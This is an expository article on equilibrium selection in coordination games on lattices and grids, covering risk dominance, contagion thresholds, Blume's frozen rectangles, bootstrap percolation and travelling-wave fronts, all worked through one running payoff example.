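# Equilibrium Selection in Games Played on Lattices

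## Coordination games, lattices and revision rules

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that studies which stable outcome players reach when a game has more than one. A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. An equilibrium is a combination that no player has reason to abandon alone. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and colleagues can all write in one file format or all in another. Either convention holds once everybody follows it, and the standard theory of rational play does not determine which one a population will reach. Since the early 1990s, economists, biologists and physicists have studied this question with models in which players sit at the points of a lattice (a line, a ring, a square grid), interact only with the players near them, and occasionally reconsider their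 choices. The equilibrium the population reaches then depends on the payoffs, the shape of the neighbourhood, and the way players revise their choices.

### The game

Two players each choose A or B without knowing the other's choice. The payoff matrix lists what a player earns in each case:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 3 | 2 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 4 |

The game is symmetric, so the same payoff table applies to both players. When one plays A and the other B, the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets 0. The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) uses the same numbers, which make a convenient running example.

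A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies at which no player can gain by switching alone. If both players choose A, each gets 3, and a player who switches alone gets 0. If both choose B, each gets 4, and a player who switches alone gets 2. If they choose differently, the A-player gets 2 but could get 4 by switching to B, and the B-player gets 0 but could get 3 by switching to A. This is a coordination game because the players are in equilibrium when they choose the same strategy and not when they choose different ones. Both equilibria are also strict, meaning that a player who switches alone does worse, whereas Nash's definition requires only that the player not do better.

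Everyone earns more when all play B than when all play A, so B is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy, A has an expected payoff of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and B only (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The strategy that does better against such an opponent is called risk-dominant, and here that is A.

If a player expects the other to choose A with probability x, the expected payoff is 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x from playing A and 4(1 − x) = 4 − 4x from playing B. A is therefore at least as good as B when x ≥ 2/5. This threshold is the critical share, q. For a player with many neighbours, A is a best response when at least two fifths of them play A, and B is a best response when at least three fifths play B. The two-player game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise and choose A with probability 2/5. Each player's average payoff is then 2.4,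 less than when both play A or both play B, and any small change in a player's expectations makes one of the pure strategies better.

The critical share q depends only on how much a player loses by deserting each common choice. A player loses 4 − 2 = 2 by leaving common B and 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving common A, so q = 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5. Games with different payoffs can therefore have the same best responses. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, values the stag at 10, shared equally, and a hare at 3. A hunter loses 5 − 3 = 2 by deserting a joint stag hunt, and 3 by chasing the stag while the other goes for a hare. These losses match the running example, with hare as A and stag as B, so going for a hare is a best response when the other hunter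 does so with probability at least 2/5.

Subtracting 2 from both entries in the "other plays B" column also leaves every comparison between A and B unchanged. The new payoffs are 3 for common A, 2 for common B and 0 for a mismatch, so A is now payoff-dominant as well. The payoff-dominant equilibrium can therefore change even when no best response does. Players who only compare A with B given what others are doing cannot detect that common B has the higher payoff in the original game.

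### The selection problem

Game theorists first tried to deal with multiple equilibria by tightening Nash's definition to exclude, for instance, equilibria that rest on threats no rational player would carry out. These refinements cannot help here because both common choices are strict equilibria. Van Damme (2002) notes in *Strategic equilibrium* that a strict equilibrium satisfies every refinement proposed so far.

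In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, set out to supply what refinements could not, a rule that picks one equilibrium in any game. Risk dominance is their concept. For games with two players and two strategies they derived it from four axioms:

1. For any two strict equilibria, exactly one of three things holds: the first dominates, the second dominates, or neither does.
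2. In a symmetric game where the players favour different equilibria, neither dominates.
3. The ranking depends only on best responses.
4. If an equilibrium already dominates or ties, making it more attractive to a player while leaving the other payoffs alone makes it dominate.

The only ranking that satisfies all four compares equilibria by the product of the players' losses from deviating. In the running example, the product is 3 × 3 = 9 for A and 2 × 2 = 4 for B.

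Yet where risk dominance and payoff dominance disagree, Harsanyi and Selten gave precedence to payoff dominance, on the ground that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. Van Damme does not find their arguments compelling, and reports that they conceded the point in their postscript. They were troubled by Robert Aumann's observation about talk before play. In a stag hunt where a hare hunter earns 3 if the other player hunts the stag and 2 if not, each player wants the other to hunt the stag, whichever animal he plans to hunt himself. He will therefore always urge it, so the urging carries no information. The objection has less force in the running example, where a player who plans to play A earns more if the other plays A too and has no motive to mislead.

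Carlsson and van Damme argue for the opposite ranking by supposing that players observe the payoffs with a slight error. At some extreme readings, one strategy is best whatever the other player does. A player with a slightly less extreme reading must allow for an opponent who saw an extreme one, and adjusts. Players with the next readings adjust to that, and so on through less extreme readings. In their example, every player ends up with the risk-dominant choice. This reasoning closely resembles a habit spreading between neighbours, and Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, points to a formal equivalence between games with incomplete information and games on networks of neighbours.

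Several papers in 1992 and 1993 shifted the question from what two perfectly rational players should conclude to what a population of fairly careless people ends up doing in the long run. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) model a population in which strategies that currently do better spread while random mutations keep disturbing play, and the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) reaches a similar result with players who respond to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one convention.

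Both models mix the whole population together. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) asked how long all this takes. He found that in a large, well-mixed population, history largely determines play over any reasonable horizon, and he compared this with players who meet only a small set of neighbours. He placed them on a circle, an arrangement that Weidenholzer traces to Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Lawrence Blume put the players on a grid and borrowed methods from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of interacting particles. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May had published a grid model of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their model involves no chance once the starting pattern is fixed. Researchers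 still use it, including for coordination games. For example, *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) runs it on a square grid for four families of two-strategy games.

Risk dominance has remained the benchmark in this literature, but whether it predicts the long-run outcome depends on players' attitudes to risk. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), risk-seeking players shift the long-run outcome towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Strong risk aversion favours the strategy with the highest minimum payoff, which in the running example is A, with a minimum of 2.

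### Lattices and neighbourhoods

The simplest lattice is a line with a player at every whole number, where each player has one neighbour on each side. Joining the ends of a finite line makes a circle. Neighbourhoods can also include the k nearest players on each side, which gives everyone 2k neighbours.

On a square grid, a player's neighbours are usually the four players directly above, below, left and right. Adding the four diagonal players gives eight neighbours, who form a 3 × 3 block with the player at its centre. More generally, a block extending n steps in each direction contains (2n + 1)² − 1 neighbours. Ellison's grid model measures distance as horizontal plus vertical steps, so a neighbourhood of radius k is a diamond containing 2k(k + 1) neighbours.

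Players on the edges of a finite grid have fewer neighbours than players in the interior, which can change their best responses. A corner player has only two neighbours and needs just one of them on A for A to be the best response, while an interior player needs two. To avoid this, modellers join the top edge to the bottom and the left edge to the right, forming a ring-shaped surface called a torus, where every player has the same number of neighbours. Morris takes the population to be infinite, which also removes the edges.

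Neighbours come in whole numbers, so the critical share of 2/5 has to be rounded up to a head count:

| Neighbourhood | Neighbours | A-neighbours needed to make A a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Line or circle, one on each side | 2 | 1 |
| Line or circle, two on each side | 4 | 2 |
| Square grid, nearest four | 4 | 2 |
| Square grid, 3 × 3 block | 8 | 4 |
| Square grid, diamond of radius 2 | 12 | 5 |
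| Square grid, 5 × 5 block | 24 | 10 |

With four neighbours, a player needs two A-neighbours to choose A for any critical share above 1/4 and up to 1/2, so under best response a game with q = 0.3 has the same dynamics as the running example. With 24 neighbours the two games differ, because eight A-neighbours suffice at q = 0.3.

In all these models a player must use the same strategy against every neighbour. Morris points out that the problem is interesting only with this restriction, because without it each pair of neighbours would play a separate two-person game. A player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each encounter. On the grid, a player with two A-neighbours and two B-neighbours earns 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10 by playing A and 2 × 4 = 8 by playing B. With one A-neighbour and three B-neighbours, playing A earns 9 and playing B earns 12.

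### Configurations, and how they differ from states of lowest energy

A configuration assigns A or B to each player on the lattice, so a 10 × 10 grid has 2^100 configurations. A Nash configuration is one in which no player gains by switching alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium of the game played by the whole lattice. The configurations where everyone plays A and where everyone plays B are both Nash configurations.

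There may be other Nash configurations, depending on the lattice. In the running example, there are none on a circle with one neighbour on each side, because any B-player next to an A-player has at least half of its neighbours playing A, which exceeds 2/5, and so wants to switch. On the grid with four neighbours, take a 2 × 2 square of A-players surrounded by B. Each A-player has two A-neighbours and each adjacent B-player has one, so all of them prefer to stay. This is a Nash configuration, and so are many others with blocks of different sizes in different places. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, a follow-up to his first lattice paper, contrasts this with a large population in which everybody plays everybody, where uniform choice is the only possibility.

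A Nash configuration resembles a ground state of a lattice gas, but the two are not the same. A lattice gas is a model from physics in which particles occupy the sites of a lattice, and each pair of neighbouring particles has an energy that depends on their types. A ground state is a configuration whose energy no local rearrangement can lower. The resemblance comes from treating strategies as particle types and payoffs as energies with the sign reversed. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* (Miękisz, 2018) explains why the two differ.

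A ground state must withstand simultaneous changes at many sites, while a Nash configuration only has to withstand single switches. Miękisz uses a game that pays 2 for common A, 1 for common B and 0 for a mismatch. On a line where everyone plays B, a player who switches alone earns 0 from each neighbour instead of 1, so nobody switches. If four players in a row switched together, the three pairs inside the group would each go from 1 to 2, the two pairs at its borders would each go from 1 to 0, and the energy would fall by one unit. All-B is therefore a Nash configuration but not a ground state, and players who revise one at a time cannot arrange the joint switch.

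Energy also belongs to a pair, whereas each player has their own payoff, and the two payoffs in a pair can differ. A switch that benefits the switcher can therefore reduce the total. In the running example, a B-player on the line with A on one side and B on the other earns 0 + 4 = 4. Changing to A would give 3 + 2 = 5, so that is the best response. But the change reduces the total payoff in the player's two pairs from 2 + 8 = 10 to 6 + 2 = 8. If enough players on a circle switch for this reason, everyone ends up with 6 instead of the 8 they would get if all played B, even though each switch raised the switcher's own payoff at the time.

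### How players revise

Under the best-response rule, a player who gets the chance to revise chooses the strategy that gives the highest payoff against the neighbours' present choices. Players do not predict what their neighbours will do next or consider how their own switch will influence them. The population may settle at any of its Nash configurations, and which one it reaches depends heavily on the starting pattern.

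Adding mistakes removes that dependence in the long run. With a small probability, the revising player does something other than the best response. These mistakes can represent slips, newcomers who do not know the local custom, or deliberate experiments. Uniform mistakes are equally likely however much payoff the player loses, whereas under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Under both rules the population can leave any configuration, and the question becomes where it spends its time when mistakes are rare.

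Imitation requires less knowledge than best response, because players copy whoever earned the most among themselves and their neighbours and need not understand the game. On a circle where a long run of A-players meets a long run of B-players, the last B-player has one neighbour of each kind and, as above, would earn 5 from A against 4 from B, so a best-responder switches to A. An imitator there sees an A-neighbour earning 5 and a B-neighbour, deeper inside the B-run, earning 8, and stays with B. The last A-player earns 5, sees an A-neighbour earning 6 and a B-neighbour earning 4, and also stays with A, so under imitation the border does not move. The literature does not always separate the two rules sharply. Weidenholzer, following William Sandholm, observes that the adjustment rule in the original model of Kandori and colleagues is a form of imitation, because players move to whichever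 strategy has earned more on average.

Models also differ in who revises when. In Blume's model, each player revises at their own random times, so two players almost never revise simultaneously. In Miękisz's, one randomly chosen player revises in each period. In Morris's, all players revise at once. *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation* (2024) notes that Ellison also used simultaneous revision in 1993.

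When players revise simultaneously, they can enter a cycle that does not depend on the payoffs of the coordination game. Suppose an even number of players are arranged in a circle, each with one neighbour on either side, and their strategies alternate ABABAB. Every A-player has two B-neighbours and so changes to B, while every B-player has two A-neighbours and changes to A. The pattern becomes BABABA after one round and returns to ABABAB after two. This cycle repeats forever, with every player mismatched against both neighbours in every round. A chequerboard on a torus with even sides alternates in the same way.

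But the cycle depends on all players revising at once. Weidenholzer gives each player only a certain probability of revising in any period, so eventually somebody misses a turn. If that player was playing B, the neighbours also play B for one round and then the alternation resumes. If that player was playing A, the two neighbours have just switched to A, which makes three A-players in a row. Each of the three has at least one A-neighbour, so they all keep A from then on. If everybody else revises on time, the run gains one player at each end every round until it fills the circle.

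## When a cluster grows and when it stalls

Suppose that players follow the best-response rule and make no mistakes. A short run of A-players then takes over a circle where each player has two neighbours, while a 2 × 2 block of A-players on the four-neighbour grid stays as it is. The payoffs and the revision rule are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the lattice.

### The contagion threshold

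In Morris's model, an infinite population starts with everybody playing B except a finite group of A-players. The contagion threshold of a lattice is the largest critical share q at which A can spread from some such group to the whole population by best response alone. If a game's critical share is above the threshold, A cannot spread to the whole population from any finite group, however large.

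The order in which players revise makes no difference, as long as everyone gets a chance from time to time. Below the threshold, A spreads to everyone from some finite group, while above it infinitely many players never play A, whichever finite group starts with it.

On the line the threshold is 1/2, because the B-player at the end of a run of A-players has one A-neighbour out of two, or n out of 2n when each player has n neighbours on each side. No lattice or network has a higher threshold. Morris proves this by counting the links between A-players and B-players. When a B-player switches to A, the player's links to A-neighbours leave the count and the links to B-neighbours enter it. If q were above 1/2, everyone who switched would have more A-neighbours than B-neighbours, so each switch would lower the count by at least one. The count is finite for a finite starting group and cannot fall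 below zero, so only finitely many players can ever join. A 2 × 2 block on the four-neighbour grid has eight links to the outside, so it could gain at most eight members.

This settles the matter for the payoff-dominant strategy. In the running example B is a best response only when at least three fifths of the neighbours play it, and 3/5 is more than 1/2. A finite group of B-players can therefore never convert an infinite population of A-players on any lattice, although everyone would earn 4 instead of 3 per neighbour if it did. (The bound assumes two strategies. If players can also pay to become bilingual, B may spread after all.)

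### Cohesive groups

A's critical share of 2/5 is below 1/2, so A can spread on some lattices. On others, a group of B-players who have most of their neighbours inside the group stops it. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of his neighbours inside it, so the member with the smallest share determines how cohesive the group is. A run of a thousand players on the line is only 1/2-cohesive, because the player at each end has one of his two neighbours outside.

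In the running example, B-players keep B as long as more than three fifths of their neighbours play it. A group of B-players that is more than 3/5-cohesive therefore never switches, whatever everyone else does. Morris gives the example of two adjacent rows running the whole length of the four-neighbour grid. Each player in them has three neighbours inside the pair (left, right, and the one in the other row) and one outside, so the group is 3/4-cohesive. If only finitely many players start with A, infinitely many such pairs contain only B-players, and A cannot spread through them.

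Conversely, if A spreads from a finite group and then stops, everyone still playing B must have less than a share q of A-neighbours, and so more than a share 1 − q of B-neighbours. The remaining players therefore form a cohesive group. The contagion threshold is thus exactly the smallest p such that, for every finite group, there is an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group outside it.

A little cohesion is enough to stop A in the running example. In a ladder, two parallel lines of players are joined so that each player's neighbours are the partner on the same rung and one player on the rung either side. A B-player at the end of a stretch of A-rungs has one A-neighbour out of three, and 1/3 is less than 2/5, so A stops, whereas it would keep spreading along a single line. The ladder is the m = 2 case of an example in which Morris places regions of m players along a line. Each player's neighbours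 are everyone else in their own region and one player in each adjacent region, and the threshold is 1/(m + 1).

### Counting neighbours beside a straight edge

On a grid, the most useful group to consider is everyone on one side of a straight line. Suppose all players below the line play A and all players above it play B. If a B-player in the row just above the line has enough A-neighbours to switch, the whole row will switch, then the next row, and so on. If not, the edge stays where it is.

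With four neighbours, the player has one A-neighbour below and needs two. With eight neighbours, the player has three A-neighbours below the line and needs four. With the 5 × 5 block, the player has ten A-neighbours out of 24, in the two rows of five below the line, and needs exactly ten.

| Lattice | Neighbours | A-neighbours needed | A-neighbours beside a straight edge | Contagion threshold | A at q = 2/5 |
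|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, one on each side | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | spreads |
| Ladder | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | stalls |
| Grid, nearest four | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | stalls |
| Grid, 3 × 3 block | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3/8 | stalls |
| Grid, diamond of radius 2 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 1/3 | stalls |
| Grid, 5 × 5 block | 24 | 10 | 10 | 5/12 | spreads |
| Three dimensions, 3 × 3 × 3 block | 26 | 11 | 9 | 9/26 | stalls |
| Three dimensions, 5 × 5 × 5 block | 124 | 50 | 50 | 25/62 | spreads |

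The general formulas come from the same count. With nearest neighbours in m dimensions, a player beside a flat face has one A-neighbour out of 2m, and the threshold is 1/(2m). For blocks of radius n in m dimensions, each layer parallel to the face holds (2n + 1)^(m−1) positions. The n layers on A's side contain n(2n + 1)^(m−1) neighbours out of a total of (2n + 1)^m − 1, so the threshold is

n(2n + 1)^(m−1) / ((2n + 1)^m − 1).

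In two dimensions this simplifies to 1/2 − 1/(4(n + 1)). The threshold is below 1/2 because the neighbours in the player's own row all still play B. They make up a quarter of the neighbours when n = 1 and a smaller share as n grows, so the threshold rises towards 1/2.

Spreading can remain possible however many dimensions the lattice has. The nearest-neighbour threshold, 1/(2m), falls towards zero as dimensions are added, but the threshold with blocks falls towards n/(2n + 1) and always stays above it. This limit is 1/3 for radius 1 and 2/5 for radius 2, so with radius 2 the running example is below the threshold in every dimension, if only just. Morris uses the contrast to warn against drawing general conclusions from any one lattice.

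### From a straight edge to a finite group

A finite group of A-players has no endless straight edge, and it is most vulnerable at its corners. Morris handles this by ordering the players in a queue. The contagion threshold is also the largest p for which some queue gives all but finitely many players at least a share p of their neighbours ahead of them. If that share is enough to make a player switch to A, and everybody up to a late enough point in the queue plays A, the next player switches, then the one after that. On a grid with block neighbourhoods, ordering players by distance from a central player works. With 5 × 5 blocks, a player far from the centre has at least ten of its 24 neighbours closer to the centre than it is, so a large enough disk of A-players grows without limit when ten A-neighbours are enough to make a player switch.

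This fails on the four-neighbour grid because the players just outside a cluster do not all have the same number of neighbours in it. The players within k steps of a centre form a diamond. Each player just outside its sloping sides has two neighbours in the diamond, but the next player out from each of the four tips has only one. In the running example, a diamond of radius 2, with 13 A-players, can grow to a 5 × 5 square at most. It may not get that far, because the A-player at each tip has only one A-neighbour. If that player revises before either of the players beside the tip has switched to A, the tip changes to B and that side of the square never fills.

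Morris turns this into a general condition. The contagion threshold is close to 1/2 if two things hold:

- The number of players within k steps of a starting group grows more slowly than exponentially in k (low neighbour growth).
- Far from the group, everybody has roughly the same share of neighbours closer to it than themselves (uniformity).

If that share varies by at most δ, the threshold is at least 1/2 − δ.

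Slow neighbour growth helps a strategy spread. A strategy that quickly reaches many people reaches people who have little contact with one another, so each has few neighbours who have already switched. This happens, for example, in a hierarchy where everybody has one superior and m subordinates. The hierarchy is uniform, since everybody below the top has one neighbour closer to the top, but the number of people reached grows exponentially and the threshold is 1/(m + 1). With two subordinates each, the threshold is 1/3, so A stalls at 2/5.

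However, low neighbour growth is not necessary. Morris combines a hierarchy, in which each player has m subordinates, with a line on which each player also knows the r nearest players on each side. He finds a threshold of at least r/(2r + m + 1). With r = 10 and m = 2 this is 10/23, or about 0.43, which is enough for A to spread in the running example. His result requires most of a player's contacts to be local, though a few can be far away.

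Where A stalls, the two strategies can coexist. Morris shows that, with low neighbour growth, an equilibrium with both strategies exists for every q from the contagion threshold up to one minus the threshold. For the eight-neighbour grid this range is 3/8 to 5/8, which includes the running example. One such equilibrium is a 4 × 4 block of A-players without its four corners, surrounded by B-players. Each of the twelve A-players has at least four A-neighbours, and no B-player has more than three.

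### Frozen rectangles

Blume analyses the four-neighbour grid for players who revise one at a time at random moments. The result depends on whether q is below or above 1/4.

When q is below 1/4, a player with a single A-neighbour does better by playing A. The running example would be in this range if the payoff when both players choose A were 7 instead of 3, which would make q = 2/9. Two adjacent A-players then never switch, because each has an A-neighbour, and everyone else eventually switches to A. A single A-player usually leads to the same outcome. At first, only five players would switch if they revised: the A-player, who would switch to B, and its four neighbours, who would switch to A. Each is equally likely to revise first, so A takes over with probability 4/5.

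Between 1/4 and 1/2, where the running example lies, a player needs two A-neighbours to play A. The population always settles eventually, and away from the borders of the grid, the remaining A-players form separate rectangles at least two players wide. The shapes must be rectangles because a B-player in an inward corner has two A-neighbours and switches, filling the corner. The rectangles must also be at least three steps apart. If a single column separates two 2 × 2 blocks, the two B-players between them each have an A-neighbour on either side, so both switch and the blocks merge into a 2 × 5 rectangle.

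On a box with borders, Blume's theorem also allows strips one player wide along an edge when q is low enough. The 1994 version of the paper gives the bound as 2/3, but an edge player has three neighbours, and Blume's discussion of such players implies that he meant 1/3. Even with that correction, the claim cannot be right for short strips. If q is below 1/3, an edge player needs only one A-neighbour, so two adjacent A-players on the edge convert the next edge player, and so on around the box. The players just inside the corners then have two A-neighbours each, and the rest of the box follows. In the running example q is above 1/3, and an edge player needs two A-neighbours like everybody else.

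With larger neighbourhoods A can grow again, and Blume calls it surprising that growth is the general case. He proves that for neighbourhoods of any shape symmetric about the player, the highest critical share at which A can grow approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhood gets larger. In one of his calculations, with an interaction radius of 5 and q below 0.42, a disk of A-players of radius 14 (636 players by his count) takes over an area of any size. If everyone interacted with everyone, A would need to start with two fifths of the population.

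A group of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a larger neighbourhood. For any given group of A-players, the critical share below which it grows therefore falls to zero as neighbourhoods expand. A wider radius makes growth possible at higher values of q, but only if the initial group is larger.

To measure how large a cluster must be to grow, Blume simulated a 41 × 41 box with a disk of A-players in the middle. He tested every disk size in a single run by first labelling each player with their distance from the centre. When a player revises, their label becomes the smallest of their neighbours' labels if one A-neighbour is enough to make them switch to A, the second smallest if two are needed, and so on. Once the labels stop changing, the players with labels up to 10 are those who would have ended up on A if the starting disk had had radius 10.

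The disk needed for A to take over grows with the radius of interaction and, at an increasing rate, with q. Even for wide neighbourhoods, the disk contains a clearly smaller share of the population than q. For some combinations of radius and q, A did not take over in any meaningful sense, and different starting disks froze into nested polygons. Repeating the runs in a 61 × 61 box changed some results slightly and others much more, so the results from the smaller box partly reflect its size.

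The random order in which players revise does not affect these results. As long as the starting disk does not shrink, A-players only accumulate. If a player switches to A in one run, the A-neighbours who caused the switch will eventually be present in any other run too.

Blume also lets players give some weight to the population as a whole. Suppose a player responds to a weighted average, with weight λ on the whole population and 1 − λ on the neighbours. When A is still rare, a player beside a large disk sees an A-share of about (1 − λ)/2, which exceeds 2/5 only if λ is below 1/5. If λ is larger, the disk no longer grows. If λ is above 3/5, even a player whose neighbours all play A would switch to B, so a small cluster disappears.

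### A-players scattered at random

So far A has started in one place. Suppose instead that each player on an infinite four-neighbour grid independently starts with A with some small probability p. Most of these A-players are isolated and soon switch to B. Some happen to form blocks, and Blume's findings might lead one to expect small rectangles of A that neither grow nor shrink, surrounded by B.

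Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013) prove in *Evolutionary games on the lattice* that if A is risk-dominant, the probability that any given player plays A tends to 1 in any number of dimensions, however small A's starting share p. In the same game without spatial structure, A would die out whenever its starting share was below q.

A finite island of B-players on the four-neighbour grid always has a corner, where a player has at most two B-neighbours. In the running example a B-player needs three to keep playing B, so every finite island shrinks from its corners until it disappears. Only an endless, unbroken barrier such as the double row could survive, and if A-players are scattered everywhere, some of them will be in the right places to break it.

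Adding A-players to the starting configuration can never lead to fewer A-players later, so the proof can treat most of the initial A-players as B-players. It divides the grid into 2 × 2 blocks, keeps only the blocks in which all four players start with A, and sets everyone else to B. Each block is kept with probability p⁴. Each remaining A-player has at least two A-neighbours and never switches, so the set of A-players can only grow from then on.

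When a B-block has an A-block to its left and another below it, the player in its lower left corner has two A-neighbours and switches to A. The players above and to the right of that corner then have two A-neighbours each and switch as well. The fourth player then switches too, so the whole block becomes A.

A large rectangle of A-blocks can grow this way. Its flat sides are stuck, as before, but if there is a single A-block anywhere in the row next to one side, the blocks beside it fill in one after another until the row is complete. A longer side is more likely to have such a block next to it. If p = 1/2, one block in sixteen starts out as all A, so a side ten blocks long has no A-block next to it about half the time, and a side a hundred blocks long less than 0.2% of the time. The chance of getting stuck falls so fast with size that a large enough rectangle has a positive probability of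 never getting stuck. An infinite grid contains infinitely many rectangles of any given size, so with certainty at least one of them never gets stuck.

Evilsizor and Lanchier formalise this with bootstrap percolation, a model from probability theory. Each site is either empty or occupied, occupied sites stay occupied for ever, and an empty site becomes occupied when at least a fixed number of its neighbours are. Roberto Schonmann proved in 1992 that if this number is two, any positive starting density fills the infinite grid. Evilsizor and Lanchier compare blocks in the game to sites in the model. The comparison has a small gap, because two occupied neighbours always fill a site, but a B-block with A-blocks on its left and right does not fill, since each of its players has only one A-neighbour. The theorem still holds on the two-dimensional grid because rectangles grow through their corners,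 so the proof does not need that case.

Morris had reached a similar view by a different argument. He defines a second threshold for random starts and cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi on large finite grids, which suggests that with four neighbours it is 1/2 instead of 1/4. On the ladder, however, both strategies survive a random start. A group of four B-players on two adjacent rungs is 2/3-cohesive, which is enough to keep them playing B permanently in the running example, and a random start leaves infinitely many such groups. Whether A can take over from a random start therefore depends on whether small groups of B-players can keep playing B by themselves, and on the square grid they cannot.

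*Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Lanchier, 2015) uses a rather different rule, treating payoffs as birth and death rates. Under this rule too, one strategy can win from an arbitrarily low density where a well-mixed population would keep whichever strategy was common at the start.

### How large the grid must be

The theorem is about infinite grids, and simulations on finite grids can behave differently. In Evilsizor and Lanchier's simulations on a 300 × 300 torus, with p small and the two strategies nearly equally risk-dominant, the population freezes with A confined to scattered rectangles. They call these simulations misleading as evidence that A cannot invade, because a grid of that size does not contain a rectangle large enough to keep growing.

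The size needed is known precisely for bootstrap percolation. *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation* (Holroyd, 2003) considers a square grid of side L. Each site starts occupied with probability p, and an empty site fills once it has at least two occupied neighbours. As the grid grows and p falls, the grid almost certainly fills if p × ln L is above π²/18, about 0.55, and almost certainly does not if it is below. The critical side is therefore about e^(0.55/p).

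The exponential arises because small rectangles rarely grow large enough for further growth to become likely. While a rectangle's sides are much shorter than 1/p, any given side probably has no occupied site next to it, so the rectangle needs a long run of luck to keep growing. The probability of such luck at any one place is exponentially small in 1/p, so the grid must be exponentially large in 1/p for it to be likely somewhere.

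Taken literally, the formula gives a side of about 240 at p = 1/10 and about 58,000 at p = 1/20, since halving the density squares the side. The formula is a limit for very small p, and a smaller grid is enough at densities like these, but the required side still grows very rapidly as A becomes rarer. The game is also less favourable to A than bootstrap percolation, because an isolated A-player may switch to B before a second A-neighbour appears, whereas an occupied site in bootstrap percolation never empties.

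Duminil-Copin and Hartarsky (2023), in *Sharp metastability transition for two-dimensional bootstrap percolation with symmetric isotropic threshold rules*, prove an equally abrupt transition for a class of models with larger neighbourhoods. The class includes the running example, the eight-neighbour grid where a player needs four A-neighbours. On that grid a straight edge cannot advance on its own, but two adjacent A-players just beyond it are enough to complete the next row, because each has three A-neighbours across the edge and one beside, and so does the next player along.

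So in a finite population, A can be certain to win in theory but stop spreading in practice. Rare mistakes can let the rectangles grow again, because a player who mistakenly chooses A next to a side has the same effect as an A-player who was there from the start.

### Fronts in the long-range limit

As neighbourhoods get larger, each player matters less and the lattice begins to resemble a continuous medium. Corners and rows lose their importance, and the question becomes which way the boundary between a region of A and a region of B moves. *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games* (Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet, 2010) derives deterministic equations for such a medium, which approximate populations of players who revise at random. The solutions include standing waves, travelling waves and patterns.

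For the best-response rule, the front can be worked out by hand. Let u be the share of A-players at a given point, and suppose each player revises once per unit of time on average. Where the share of A in the neighbourhood is above q, all players who revise take A, so u rises at rate 1 − u. Where that share is below q, they all take B, so u falls at rate u. Suppose a straight front advances into a region of B-players at speed c. Ahead of the front, u is zero. At a distance s behind it, players have been switching for time s/c, so u = 1 − e^(−s/c).

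A player exactly at the front must see a share q of A-players, because that is where the best response changes. Half the neighbourhood is ahead and contains no A-players. If the neighbourhood is a square of radius 1, the other half contributes

½ [1 − c(1 − e^(−1/c))] = q.

The left-hand side falls from nearly 1/2 for a very slow front to nearly zero for a very fast one, so there is exactly one speed for every q below 1/2. There is none for q above 1/2, where the front moves the other way and B takes over. In the running example c is about 0.2, so with 11 × 11 neighbourhoods (radius 5) the front advances about one row in the time an average player takes to revise once. At q = 0.3 it would move more than twice as fast, and at q = 1/2 it stands still.

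A strategy is risk-dominant exactly when its q is below 1/2. *Equilibrium Selection via Travelling Waves* (Hofbauer 1997) uses such fronts to justify choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two strategies. This gives the concept a foundation quite different from the axioms of Harsanyi and Selten. Players in the model don't compare the two equilibria. A player at the boundary sees about as many A-players as B-players, and the risk-dominant strategy is by definition the better reply to an even split.

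The idea predates the best-response version. *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's* (Hutson and Vickers, 1992) proves that a travelling wave can replace one evolutionarily stable strategy with another. (A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers playing something else cannot invade a population that uses it.) Models like theirs combine diffusion in space with the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. In the running example, the replicator equation makes u grow at the rate u(1 − u)(5u − 2). The front advances towards B if the integral of this expression from u = 0 to u = 1 is positive, and here it equals 1/12. In general, the integral is one twelfth of the difference between two losses: what a player loses by leaving A when everyone else plays A, minus what a player loses by leaving B when everyone else plays B. The risk-dominant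 strategy therefore advances here too.

The agreement breaks down with more strategies. In *Travelling waves for games in economics and biology*, Hofbauer, Hutson and Vickers (1997) say that one equilibrium dominates another if it drives the other out along a travelling wave under the replicator equation. They construct games between two players in different roles where this relation is not transitive, so one convention can displace a second, and the second a third, without the first displacing the third. The relation therefore cannot coincide with risk dominance, although Hofbauer had shown that it does under best response. Which equilibrium advances can thus depend on how players revise their strategies as well as on their payoffs.

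If all conventions give the same payoff, neither side of a boundary has an advantage. McAlister, Fefferman and Mengesha (2025), in *Nonlinear Nonlocal Diffusion Equations for the Analysis of Coordination*, study this case for strategies that vary continuously, such as dialects, where similar choices are partly compatible. Their model cannot address equilibrium selection in the usual sense, as they note, but it explains how players who all want to coordinate can settle into separate bands, each with its own convention.

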